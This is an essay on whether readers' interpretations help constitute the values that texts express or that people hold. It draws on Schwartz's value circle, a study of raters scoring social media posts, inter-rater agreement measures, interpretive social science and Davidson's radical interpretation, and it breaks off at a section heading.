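# Whether an observer's interpretation helps constitute the human values being measured

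## Values, expressions of values and the people who read them

In psychology, a person's values are the broad goals that guide their choices and judgments. Researchers measure them mainly by asking people about themselves or by asking readers which values a text expresses. Both methods depend on somebody's interpretation. People disagree about whether the observer finds a value that was already there or whether the observer's interpretation is part of what makes it the value it is.

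In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate social media posts for the values they express. One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" All the raters agreed that it strongly expresses universal concern, a commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people, and that it does not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a strong reminder to be humble when judging whether another person has a disability, while others found much less humility in it.

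The post's author has *held values*, which guide her choices and judgements whether or not she posts anything. The post has a *value expression*, the degree to which the text shows a given value. Each rater produces a *reading*, a judgement of which values the text expresses and how strongly. The raters' readings differ on humility. This difference does not settle whether the expression itself varies from reader to reader, and it is not yet evidence about the author.

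A post can easily express a value its author doesn't hold, and can even express one its author rejects. A copywriter could write the disabilities post for a client and care little about equality. When Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out posts for rating, they told it to count a value as present whether the message supports or opposes it. Under that rule, a post that mocks tradition expresses tradition, though its author presumably rejects it.

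### Schwartz's theory of values

The list of values in the study comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. A trans-situational goal stays the same from one setting to another. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object, such as a tax.

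Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists six features of values. Values are beliefs tied closely to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards by which people judge actions, policies and other people. Each person ranks them by importance. The sixth feature is that trade-offs among values guide action, since most acts bear on several values at once. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

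That last feature makes any single act or opinion weak evidence of a held value. Suppose a survey asks people to choose the most important goal for their country, and a respondent picks protecting free speech. Schwartz notes that this would normally suggest openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could give the same answer.

Schwartz and colleagues arrange 19 values in a circle, which they describe as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the last value in the table is next to the first on the circle.

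| Value | Its goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities | Openness to change |
| Self-direction of action | Freedom to decide what one does | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
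| Dominance | Power through control over people | Self-enhancement |
| Resources | Power through control of material and social resources | Self-enhancement |
| Face | Protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation | Between self-enhancement and conservation |
| Personal security | Safety in one's immediate surroundings | Conservation |
| Societal security | Safety and stability in the wider society | Conservation |
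| Tradition | Preserving cultural, family or religious traditions | Conservation |
| Conformity to rules | Compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations | Conservation |
| Interpersonal conformity | Not upsetting or harming other people | Conservation |
| Humility | Recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things | Between conservation and self-transcendence |
| Caring | Devotion to the welfare of one's own group | Self-transcendence |
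| Dependability | Being a reliable member of one's own group | Self-transcendence |
| Universal concern | Equality, justice and protection for all people | Self-transcendence |
| Preservation of nature | Care for the natural environment | Self-transcendence |
| Tolerance | Acceptance of people who differ from oneself | Self-transcendence |

Two values are neighbours when a person can pursue both in one act. Defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, but it violates conformity, which lies across the circle. Similarly, seeking success for oneself is compatible with seeking power but tends to get in the way of helping others. People can still hold competing values, and Schwartz (2022) notes that they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the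 value directly opposite is not always the one in sharpest conflict.

Humility sits on the border between self-transcendence and conservation on this map because people may give up their own interests either out of concern for others or to comply with what society expects. The disabilities post drew a unanimous yes on a self-transcendence value, a unanimous no on a conservation value, and a split on humility. One post cannot show that being on a border causes disagreement, but it would not be surprising if it did.

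The word "humility" is a second possible source of the split. Schwartz defines humility as recognising one's own insignificance. Being slow to judge a stranger's health is humility in an everyday sense, but it fits that definition only loosely. Two raters could understand the post in the same way and still differ because they have different concepts of humility.

With other posts, readers differ over what the text is about. One post in the study tells of an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater wrote that it is important to thank the people who inspire us, which Epstein and colleagues connect with caring and dependability. Another thought the story was about the player's success, and therefore about achievement, which lies on the opposite side of the circle from caring and dependability.

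### Ground-truth labels and agreement

Anyone who wants a computer to detect values in text needs labelled examples. A *ground-truth label* is the label that a developer treats as correct when training or testing a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines ground truth as the value (in the mathematical sense) of the target variable for a labelled item, and notes that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real-world value.

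When several raters label the same text, developers often merge their answers into a *consensus label* by averaging or by majority vote. Suppose five raters score a post for humility from 0 to 6 and give 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6. The average is 2.4, which rounds to 2, a score none of them gave. Whether such a label should be called the truth depends partly on how closely the raters agree. Researchers measure this *inter-rater agreement* in several ways.

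The obvious measure of agreement, the share of answers on which two raters agree, is misleading when the thing they are looking for is rare. Artstein describes a search through more than 19,000 words of text for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. If two raters each marked 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98 per cent of the text. The same problem arises with values, since most posts express few of the 19 and most of the answers are zeros.

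Guessing also produces some agreement. UKP Lab's *DKPro Agreement 2.0* (2014), a tutorial from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives the simplest case: two raters who guess at random between two categories agree half the time, and with three categories a third of the time. Researchers therefore use *chance-corrected* measures, of which Cohen's kappa is among the best known. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give, and divides the result by the largest gain over chance that was possible:

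kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two raters judge ten posts for humility, and each says yes to two. They agree on one yes and seven noes, which is eight of the ten posts, or 0.8. If each had chosen two posts at random, both would say yes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would say no with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is rather modest despite the 80 per cent agreement. The two gene-hunters score just below zero by the same calculation.

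Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes-or-no answers better than a scale on which 5 and 6 are nearly the same judgement. Weighted coefficients treat large gaps as worse than small ones. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio favour weighted measures for many labelling tasks but concede that the resulting number is even harder to interpret.

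*Rank correlation* asks whether two raters put the values of a post in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each rater's scores with ranks and then correlates the ranks. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Take just four values:

| | Universal concern | Humility | Caring | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
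| Rater B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Rater C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A and B differ only in the order of humility and caring, and their rank correlation is 0.8. A and C put all four values in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though C found much less of nearly every value.

Epstein and colleagues chose rank correlation partly because some people use the high end of any scale more freely than others. They call it a conservative measure that gives a lower bound on agreement. There is a good case for that, because it can understate agreement. If two raters each find a single faint value in a post, and the two values differ, the correlation falls slightly below zero although the raters agree on 17 of the 19 values. If both find no values at all, the correlation is undefined, and the analysis drops a case of perfect agreement. A low rank correlation therefore cannot be read directly as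 the share of judgements on which people differ. But rank correlation can also overstate agreement, because it does not register differences in strength that leave the ranking unchanged, such as the disagreement between raters A and C about how strongly the post expresses humility.

### Who the observer is

The word "observer" can refer to three parties. The first is an *outside reader*, who judges another person's text or behaviour, as the raters of the disabilities post did.

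The second is *the person whose values the researcher wants to measure*. Even self-knowledge seems to require interpretation, since Schwartz holds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions and do so mainly when two cherished values conflict. In the questionnaire he designed for the European Social Survey, respondents read short portraits of people, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and answer "How much like you is this person?" To answer, they have to interpret both the portrait and themselves. Schwartz also worried that self-reports might be lip service, so he looked for links with behaviour such as voting and choice of university subject. That check only makes sense if a held value is something more than what a person reports.

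One person can take both roles. *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* describes a study in which 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States reported their own values and rated both their own behaviour and a partner's.

The third possible observer is *the researcher, together with the instrument* the researcher builds. Small choices in building the instrument can change the result. A survey by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into materialists and post-materialists according to the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz reports a test in which Clarke and colleagues replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", which substantially changed the number of people in each group. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high.

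The list of values is also a choice. Schwartz's earlier theory had ten values, which did not include humility, and counted items such as "humble" and "accepting my portion in life" towards tradition. For a rater using that list who found the disabilities post humble, the closest value would have been tradition, the only one that all the actual raters ruled out. Schwartz had already acknowledged in 1992 that his division of the continuum was arbitrary.

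None of this yet settles whether observers make values or only find them. A badly designed thermometer gives bad readings even though the room's temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer.

### Two strengths of the question

An observer who helps *constitute* a value does more than influence it. Parents who keep calling a child generous may cause her to become generous, and everyone in this debate can accept that. Constitution is a closer relation. For example, winning an election consists in having the most valid votes, so the votes neither detect an existing winner nor cause someone to win. The question is whether an observer's interpretation is related to a value more as votes are to a winner, or more as a thermometer is to the temperature of a room.

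The weaker version, *interpretivism*, is the view that readers help constitute what a text expresses. On this view, the degree of humility in the disabilities post depends partly on the reader's experience and concepts. According to *realism*, what a text expresses is a fact independent of anyone's reading, so at least some of the raters who disagreed about the post's humility were wrong.

On the stronger version, observers help constitute people's held values, so whether the post's author values humility depends partly on how someone interprets her, or could interpret her. This is close to *interpretationism*, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which having beliefs, desires and values consists in being interpretable as having them. Realists about held values reply that the author's humility guides her choices whether or not anyone is there to interpret them.

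How plausible the claim is depends on who the observer is. It is fairly easy to accept that a person's understanding of herself is part of what she values. It is much harder to accept that a stranger's reading of her posts could be part of it, and harder still that the wording of a questionnaire could be.

The weaker claim does not entail the stronger. A reader could accept that the post has no single correct humility score and still insist that its author either cares about humility or does not. Epstein and colleagues had raters judge posts but did not measure the values held by the people who wrote them. Even wide disagreement among the raters bears first on what texts express, and a conclusion about what anybody values needs a separate argument.

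## The interpretivist view that the reader helps decide what a text expresses

According to interpretivism, the words of a text only partly determine what it expresses. An interpretivist can agree with the raters that the disabilities post expresses universal concern and not tradition, because the words determine both points. But the words don't determine whether the post expresses humility, so two readers can reach different answers without either being mistaken.

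The idea comes from interpretive social science, where researchers study people by working out what words and actions mean to those involved. Writers in that tradition hold that interpretation helps create social reality. They disagree about whose interpretation does this, and some of their answers don't fit well when one person is reading a stranger's post.

### Interpretive social science

*H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (Crabtree, 2024) traces the interpretivist tradition to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. In 1883 Dilthey attacked Auguste Comte's positivism, which aimed to study society as natural scientists study nature, through exact measurement and general laws. Émile Durkheim later took this approach when he compared suicide rates across eleven countries and explained them by social forces that act on individuals from outside. Dilthey thought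 that people understand a sentence, gesture or action as part of a way of life they already know. Crabtree's example is a signpost, which people understand because they know about roads and footpaths.

The philosopher Charles Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, argues that a situation or an action always has its meaning for somebody, whether one person, a group or human beings in general. Its meaning also depends on contrasts with other meanings. For example, an employee's manner can be respectful, cringing or ironic only in a society that has relations of command. Taylor says that a text has a meaning "expressed by or for a subject". Snow crystals have patterns too, but nobody expresses anything in them, so he thinks any choice among ways of sorting those patterns is arbitrary.

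This gives the interpretivist a starting point, since a reader is somebody for whom a text has meaning. But when Taylor says that interpretation partly constitutes what it interprets, he means interpreters other than the reader, including the person herself. Someone who learns a richer vocabulary for emotions, perhaps from a novel, often comes to have a richer emotional life, and Taylor sees no sharp line between noticing more and feeling more. He still denies that believing something about oneself makes it true, because people can be wrong or inauthentic about themselves. His claim about self-interpretation concerns what matters to a person, so it applies more to the values she holds than to what her posts express.

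The other interpreter is a community. Marking and counting slips of paper amounts to voting only among people who distinguish a real choice from a forced one. Similarly, Taylor contrasts modern bargaining with life in a traditional Japanese village, where decisions required unanimity and consensus would have broken down if two parties had openly pursued opposed aims. He thinks it would be wrong to say that the villagers bargained as modern people do but lacked the words for it. The practice and the language for it arise together, and no individual can create either alone.

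In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which Epstein and colleagues cite, the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argue that people build institutions through shared habits, and that the next generation meets those institutions as facts. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money, but a shopper who decides that hers is worth double still can't spend it for more than its face value. What a society constructs can be independent of what any one member thinks, so social construction alone does not imply that each reader helps decide what a post expresses.

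Epstein and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Interpretive Research in HCI* by Soden, Toombs and Thomas (2024), an article on human-computer interaction research. According to Crabtree, it criticizes reviewers for judging interpretive studies by positivist standards, for example by dismissing a study because it has few interviews or by demanding a score for agreement between the people who coded them. A researcher can agree with this criticism without having a view on what makes a post express humility. The article is also a slightly awkward source for a study that measures agreement among more than a thousand raters, but citing it isn't contradictory, because Epstein and colleagues treat low agreement as a finding about readers and not as a defect in their study.

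The interpretivist tradition treats some interpretations as better than others. Klein and Myers (1999) proposed principles for conducting and evaluating interpretive field studies, which would be pointless if no interpretation could be better than another. They also acknowledge many forms of interpretivism besides their own, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which claim a writer is making.

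### The argument in steps

The case for interpretivism about texts has four steps:

1. Value concepts are open-textured: no definition settles in advance every case to which they might apply.
2. A text underdetermines which values apply to it. Its words, even together with a definition, often fit several judgements about what it expresses and how strongly.
3. Readers complete the judgement from their own experience.
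4. More than one of the completed readings can be competent. Each reader may have understood the words and the value, and paid attention.

The interpretivist concludes that what the text expresses depends partly on who reads it.

A sceptic can answer that such texts are merely ambiguous. An ambiguous sentence has two or more separate meanings, and its writer usually intended one of them. If a friend suggests meeting at the bank and someone goes to the river, she has misunderstood, and her interpretation has not helped constitute what the friend said. One more sentence would have prevented the mistake. If the humility case is like this, clearer instructions and more context should remove most of the disagreement, and the disagreement does not show that readers help constitute what a text expresses.

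The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term **open texture** for concepts that leave unforeseen cases undecided. The sceptic says raters disagree because "humility" has an everyday sense and Schwartz's sense, and that they would agree if they all used the same one. Differences in vocabulary certainly cause some disagreements. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a review of why raters disagree, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe supposed errors by Venezuelan image labellers that arose because an English word and its Spanish translation covered slightly different objects. A better translation would presumably prevent those disagreements.

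But fixing the sense of "humility" does not settle whether the disabilities post expresses it. Even if every rater uses Schwartz's definition, they must still decide whether reminding people that nobody can see every disability means asking them to recognise their insignificance or only the limits of their eyesight. A researcher could add a clause about the limits of one's knowledge, but another post would soon raise a question that the new clause left open. This difficulty is not ambiguity, because it remains after raters have chosen one sense of the word.

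Epstein and colleagues had their raters practise on four invented posts, which they had to answer correctly before going on, and then take a test on four more. The raters still disagreed widely about the real posts. This is some evidence that the disagreement did not come from ambiguity alone, but it is not strong, because the test covered only two values, self-direction of action and face, and a rater could pass with two of the four answers wrong. The raters may well have started work with different ideas of humility.

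So the first step holds, but it is modest, because concepts unrelated to values are open-textured too. Fleisig and colleagues mention raters who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", but hardly anyone would conclude from this that viewers help make a sparrow a bird.

A text's words may not settle what it expresses. "Not all disabilities are visible!" could be a plea for equal treatment, a rebuke to people who judge strangers or a plain statement of fact. Ambiguity is a serious rival explanation here, because raters often lack information that would help them choose between readings. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that judgements of hate speech changed when raters learned the probable race of a text's author. In a survey of crowdworkers by Huang and colleagues, more than half wanted more context. Judgements can also depend on the purpose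 of the task. Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code mentioned. A sceptic will reply that these are two different questions, each of which may have one correct answer.

More context would not remove every difference, though. One reader took the story of the footballer who thanked his fourth-grade teacher to be about gratitude, and another took it to be about success. Both knew that he had succeeded and that he had thanked her, but they differed over which fact gives the story its point. The story may express both caring and achievement, and each reader may have noticed only one. That would explain why they named different values, but it would not determine how strongly the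 story expresses each, such as whether achievement deserves a 2 or a 5.

Taylor argues that discussion may not settle such a case, because someone who defends an interpretation of one passage has to appeal to other passages, and these will persuade her critic only if he reads them in the right way too. Philosophers call this the hermeneutical circle. Taylor contrasts interpretations with brute data, which nobody can dispute by offering another interpretation. A count of the words in a post is close to brute data, but someone can dispute a humility score by interpreting the post differently.

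Questionnaires also depend on interpretation. A political scientist can record as a plain fact that a respondent agreed with a statement about free speech. But the researcher chose that statement based on an understanding of the values in question, and Taylor points out that a critic can dispute that understanding. This makes it hard to prove that a reading is correct, but there may still be a fact that makes it correct or incorrect.

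A reader's experience may affect which values they find in the post. A woman with a heart condition, whom strangers have scolded for using a disabled parking space, may find a strong call for humility in it. Someone who has only read about disability policy may think first of equal rights. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022), a work on data analysis and visualisation, presents observers as constructing different interpretations of the same information, partly because of their different positions. Fleisig and colleagues cite several studies in which raters' judgements varied with their politics, demographics or membership of a community.

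Yet experience also guides people through ordinary ambiguity. An angler may wrongly take "bank" to mean a riverbank, and his experience explains the mistake but doesn't make his reading correct. The woman's case differs in that she can offer her experience as a reason, by explaining what strangers assumed about her and why she reads the post as a reproach to them. If the other reader understands her explanation and still finds little humility in the post, the two no longer seem to be choosing between senses of a word.

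A realist can accept the woman's reason and treat it as expertise. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a member of an affected community may know more than other raters about the context of a text, in which case the average label could be the biased one. That is a good argument for listening to her, but an odd one for an interpretivist to rely on, because if she knows better what the post expresses, then there is a fact about what it expresses that the other readers have missed.

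The interpretivist argument depends mostly on its last step. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a text might have no ground-truth label. The task may be underspecified, so that raters answer slightly different questions, or reasonable people may fully understand the task and still have different opinions. Ambiguity explains only the first kind of disagreement, so the interpretivist has to show that some disagreements remain even when raters fully understand the task.

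Even if a text has several competent readings, it doesn't follow that more than one is correct. A competent reading is one that a skilled reader could reach, and skilled readers can be mistaken. Two competent radiologists can study the same X-ray carefully and disagree about whether it shows a fracture, and at most one of them is right. The conclusion that several readings are correct follows only if there is no fact about what the text expresses beyond what competent readers would find.

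There is a reasonable case for this premise. When people disagree about an X-ray, the condition of the bone determines who is right. It is hard to find an equivalent for the humility of a post. The author's intention is not enough, because people often express things they did not intend, and whoever wrote the disabilities post presumably never intended a humility score of 4 rather than 3. The conventions of English rule out reading the post as an expression of tradition, but they do not determine its humility score. Only the reader seems able to settle what intention and convention leave open.

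But perhaps nothing settles how much humility the post expresses. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and people do not usually infer that he is bald for one observer and not for another. In the same way, the post might express some humility, to no exact degree, for everyone. An interpretivist has to explain why the reader settles the matter when it could stay unsettled. The best answer is probably Taylor's thought that meaning is always for somebody. If expressing humility is a way of meaning something to people, it makes sense that how much humility a post expresses depends partly on them. That answer is plausible, but it would work equally well if those people were a whole community rather than a single reader.

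### From "interpretivism" to "perspectivism"

Epstein and colleagues called their view interpretivism in the November 2025 version of their paper and perspectivism in the March 2026 version. Their explanation stayed nearly the same. In the later version, they write that "different people will have different subjective experiences of the same situation".

A realist can accept this psychological claim, just as they can accept that two witnesses may experience the same car crash very differently. If readers experience the disabilities post differently, that explains why they give it different scores for humility, but the post may still have a correct score that some of them missed. The claim becomes constitutive only if we add that a reader's experience is part of what makes it true that the post expresses humility.

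Epstein and colleagues go further elsewhere in the paper. They call both interpretations of the disabilities post valid, and attribute the difference to how people understand the post and how they conceive of humility. They also say that there is no single ground truth in every case, which allows that some cases have one. Their procedure fits the view that some do, since they gave raters practice posts with right and wrong answers.

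Their definition of value expression mentions only the post and the attributes associated with a value, not the post's readers. In one of their questionnaires, the question is to what extent a post "reflects" a value, without the words "to you". A realist could use both unchanged. The textbook chapter *Interpretive research* comes closer to what an interpretivist needs. It describes interpretive research as assuming that social reality is not singular, which is a claim about reality and not only about people's experience of it.

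The change of name matters because people who build classifiers already use "perspectivism" for the practice of keeping and modelling raters' differing labels instead of merging them into one. A realist, who doesn't believe that readers help constitute what a text expresses, might still adopt that practice. A company may want to predict which posts a particular user will find arrogant, whether or not the user is right. A researcher may want to preserve the labels of a well-informed minority that a majority vote would discard.

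In that sense the later name suits the study better. Epstein and colleagues built a system that predicts how a particular person will label a post, and it can succeed or fail at this whether or not interpretivism is true. The psychological claim is enough to justify building it. But their statement that both readings are valid depends on the constitutive claim, which accurate predictions of people's labels cannot establish.

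### Response-dependence

The constitutive claim can take a precise form:

*Text T expresses value V for reader R if and only if R, attentive and informed, would take T to express V.*

Philosophers call a property response-dependent when having it consists in a tendency to produce a certain response in certain observers under certain conditions. Being funny is a fairly natural example. A joke is funny if it would amuse suitable people who heard it properly told, and it is hard to see what else its being funny could amount to. The formula treats value expression in a similar way. Since raters give scores and not only yes-or-no answers, there is also a version with degrees:

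degree of V in T for R = the score R would give T for V if R were attentive and informed

The word "would" means that nobody has to read the post for it to express something. A draft that its author deletes unread can still express humility for a given person, provided that she would have found humility in it. The same word leaves some room for mistakes. If a tired rater skims the disabilities post and gives humility a 0, but would have given it a 4 on a careful reading, then the post expresses humility to degree 4 for him and his 0 was wrong. (Whether this is enough room for error matters a great deal to measurement.)

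"Informed" can cover knowing the language, the definition of the value and the conversation in which the post appeared, but it can't cover knowing which values the post expresses. If it did, the formula would be true on any theory, because readers who know which values a text expresses will take it to express those values.

Even with a proper account of "informed", a realist might accept the formula. A perfect thermometer fits the same kind of formula, since it reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees. If attentive and informed readers were perfect detectors of humility, their judgements would likewise match the facts without helping to make them. The interpretivist therefore has to add that T expresses V for R *because* R would take T to express V, and not the other way round. The two views differ over this claim, and counting how often readers agree cannot establish it.

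The phrase "for R" makes expression relative to a reader, which makes disagreement between readers harder to explain. Suppose that after careful reading one rater would give the post 5 for humility and another would give it 1. On this version both are right, because each score describes what the post expresses for the rater who gave it. Their judgements conflict no more than those of two people facing each other who place the same door on the left and on the right. But readers who argue about a post usually think they disagree. The interpretivist can say that they are trying to persuade each other to adopt a way of reading. That may well describe some arguments about texts, but it is less convincing when one reader tells another that she has missed the point.

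A version that refers to a community keeps more of the disagreement:

*Text T expresses value V in community C if and only if attentive and informed members of C would generally take T to express V.*

On the community version, a single reader can be careful and well informed but still wrong. A rater might understand Schwartz's definition of tradition and sincerely find tradition in the disabilities post. She is mistaken on this version because other competent readers would not agree with her. On the individual version, the post expresses tradition for her. An interpretivist who dislikes that result might say that she can't really be informed, but this comes close to counting readers as informed only if they give the expected answer.

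The community version also has better support in the tradition. Taylor, like Berger and Luckmann, describes meanings that people sustain together. He distinguishes these shared meanings, the common terms in which people argue, from agreement in what they believe. He observes that some of the most bitter conflicts, such as the Reformation, arise because each side understands the other so well. Raters can likewise share a concept of humility and disagree about whether a post expresses it. A majority vote among them counts opinions, so it measures the shared concept at best indirectly.

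The community version gives no answer when a community is split. If five careful readers would score a post 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6 for humility, they would not generally give any one score, so the post has no settled degree of humility in their community. The individual version gives a separate answer for each reader. Neither result is absurd, but a researcher would report very different things depending on the version used.

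The result also depends on how the community is defined. Disabled readers might generally find a call for humility in the post while Americans as a whole do not. The post would then express humility in the smaller community but not in the larger one, and the formula does not specify which community to use. A researcher who keeps dividing communities to remove such disagreements will eventually reach communities of one reader, where the two versions give the same result.

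Both versions concern texts only. For the stronger claim, about persons, the usual starting points are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

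## Philosophical theories on which having a value depends on being interpretable

If interpretationism is right, the woman who wrote the disabilities post values humility because a suitable interpreter with enough evidence about her life would interpret her as valuing it. Interpretationists usually argue that nobody could work out her values without also working out her beliefs and desires.

### Radical interpretation

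In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) considers how someone could understand a speaker without a translator or any prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks. He calls this radical interpretation. At the start, the interpreter doesn't know what the speaker's words mean, what she believes, or what she wants. What she says depends on what her words mean and what she believes, and what she does depends on what she believes and what she wants. An interpreter who knew two of the three unknowns could look for the third.

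An interpreter needs evidence that she can collect before she understands any of the speaker's words. Davidson chooses evidence about which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, and which events in the world cause that preference. The interpreter could in principle learn both without knowing what either sentence means.

Davidson starts with the logical words, drawing on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. If a sentence would be better news than an empty truth such as "It will rain or it won't", its negation can't be better news as well. Davidson shows that this pattern of preferences can be used to identify the connective "not both", which is enough to define "not", "and" and "or".

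Next the interpreter calculates how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and how much she wants it to be true. If an empty truth has desirability 0, then for any sentence *s* that she is not indifferent to:

probability of *s* = 1 / (1 − desirability of *s* / desirability of not-*s*)

Suppose that winning a raffle has desirability 9 for her and not winning has desirability −1. She then gives winning a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. This is intuitive, since someone who would be delighted to win and only slightly sorry to lose must have expected to lose. The interpreter has inferred both a belief and a desire from her preferences alone.

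The interpreter can only then work out what most of the sentences mean. If the speaker becomes confident of a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, and loses confidence when it isn't, the interpreter tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. Interpreting words for things nobody can observe directly takes longer and depends on what the speaker treats as evidence for what.

But the speaker might instead mean that the tea is ready, and mistake coffee for tea every time. The interpreter needs the *principle of charity* to exclude such readings. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas distinguish two strands. Correspondence means treating the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and coherence means treating her as largely rational, both by the interpreter's own standards.

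Davidson thinks that without charity there would be nothing to interpret, so it is a requirement of interpretation rather than optional advice to think well of people. For example, a person can have a false belief about a disease only if she has enough true beliefs about what diseases are, because otherwise there would be no reason to suppose she was thinking about disease at all.

*Rationality and Charity* (1983), an article in *Philosophy of Science*, objects that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret their subjects as irrational, and that a correct translation may make what someone says contradictory or absurd. Davidson can accept individual cases of this kind. He writes at length about self-deception and weakness of will, and claims only that irrationality makes sense against a background of coherence. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the principle of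 charity rather imprecise, since he also says that the limits on intelligible error are vague.

### The interpreter's own values as the standard

Davidson applied this account to values in "Judging Interpersonal Interests", a 1986 essay that appears in the collection as "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values". He starts with a woman who is selling a house that two people want. She judges that one of them wants it more than the other does, and Davidson asks what could make her judgement correct.

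The buyers' choices aren't enough to compare how much different buyers care. In *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, Rossi (2006) shows why by scoring each person's best option as 1 and worst as 0. Because the scores compare each option only with that person's own best and worst, two people might both give an option 0.5 even if one cares ten times as much as the other about everything on the list.

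The economist John Harsanyi argued that comparisons of how much different people want something are factual, because it would be unscientific to suppose that two people who are alike in every observable way differ in how much they want it. Davidson replies that the supposed fact explains nothing. If one man will work for lower wages than another, each man's own preferences predict the wage he will accept, and stretching the scale used to measure one man's preferences doesn't change the prediction. A rule that gives everyone's best and worst options equal weight doesn't help either, because choosing that rule is itself a decision about fairness.

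Davidson himself answers that interpreters provide the basis for comparison as soon as they attribute desires to anyone. An interpreter describes another person's desire with a sentence of her own, such as "She wants people to be humble about what they can't see." That sentence gets its meaning for the interpreter from the part it plays in her own thoughts, feelings and actions. If the other person's attitude played an entirely different part in that person's life, the interpreter would be wrong to describe it with that sentence.

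For example, suppose an interpreter decides that the person who wrote the disabilities post values humility, but then finds that this person admires boasting, enjoys making snap judgements about strangers and never regrets them. The interpreter should conclude that the writer values something else, not that the writer values humility in an unusual way.

Someone interpreting another person's values therefore works under the same two constraints as someone interpreting beliefs. She looks for preferences that are consistent with one another and that seem reasonable by her own standards of what is worth wanting. She presumes that similar causes produce similar evaluations in other people and in herself, although further evidence often overrides this presumption. Davidson says that the presumption is a condition of interpreting anyone correctly, not an empirical generalisation or a convenient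 assumption.

Evidence that raters see their own values in texts would not confirm Davidson's theory. A rater who reads her politics into a stranger's post has a bias that she could in principle correct. Davidson, however, thinks that nobody could interpret others without relying on their own central values as a standard, and that an interpreter must largely share these values with anyone she can understand.

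He concludes that attributions of value are objective, even when an interpreter uses her own standards. Using them would distort another person's desires only if we had some other concept of what those desires are really like, and he thinks we have none. The best interpretation anyone can devise is therefore as objective as possible.

A realist will object to that step. Surveyors have to use instruments, but it doesn't follow that a field's width consists in what surveyors would find. Similarly, the fact that interpreters must rely on their own values shows at most how they find out what other people value. To reach the constitutive claim, Davidson also needs the premise that there is nothing more to having a desire than what a good interpretation would reveal, and his account of method doesn't establish that premise.

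### Rival interpretations and temperature scales

An interpreter with three unknowns to adjust can often fit the same evidence in more than one way. Suppose the post's author says that she keeps quiet about strangers' parking because she is humble. One interpreter takes "humble" in Schwartz's sense and attributes to her the slightly odd belief that keeping quiet is a way of recognising one's insignificance. Another takes the word to mean "slow to judge" and doesn't need to attribute that belief. Both interpretations fit what she says because the difference in belief makes up for the difference in meaning.

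Davidson considers rival interpretations harmless. He compares them to rival temperature scales in "What is Present to the Mind?", a talk that Dennett (1991) quotes in *Real Patterns*. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius. The two numbers don't contradict each other, and nobody infers from the difference that temperature isn't real. In the same way, two interpreters can use different sentences to capture everything significant about one person's thoughts.

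If the comparison is right, interpreters have little influence over what anyone values. Choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit doesn't change a room's temperature. Similarly, a researcher who divides Schwartz's circle into 19 values instead of ten changes the terms she uses to report a person's priorities, but may not change anything about the person.

The comparison works only if one interpretation can be converted into the other. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit, and the warmer of two days has the higher reading on both scales. But if one interpreter predicts that the author will apologise after misjudging a stranger, and another predicts that she will defend herself, no such conversion can make both predictions true.

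### The intentional stance and real patterns

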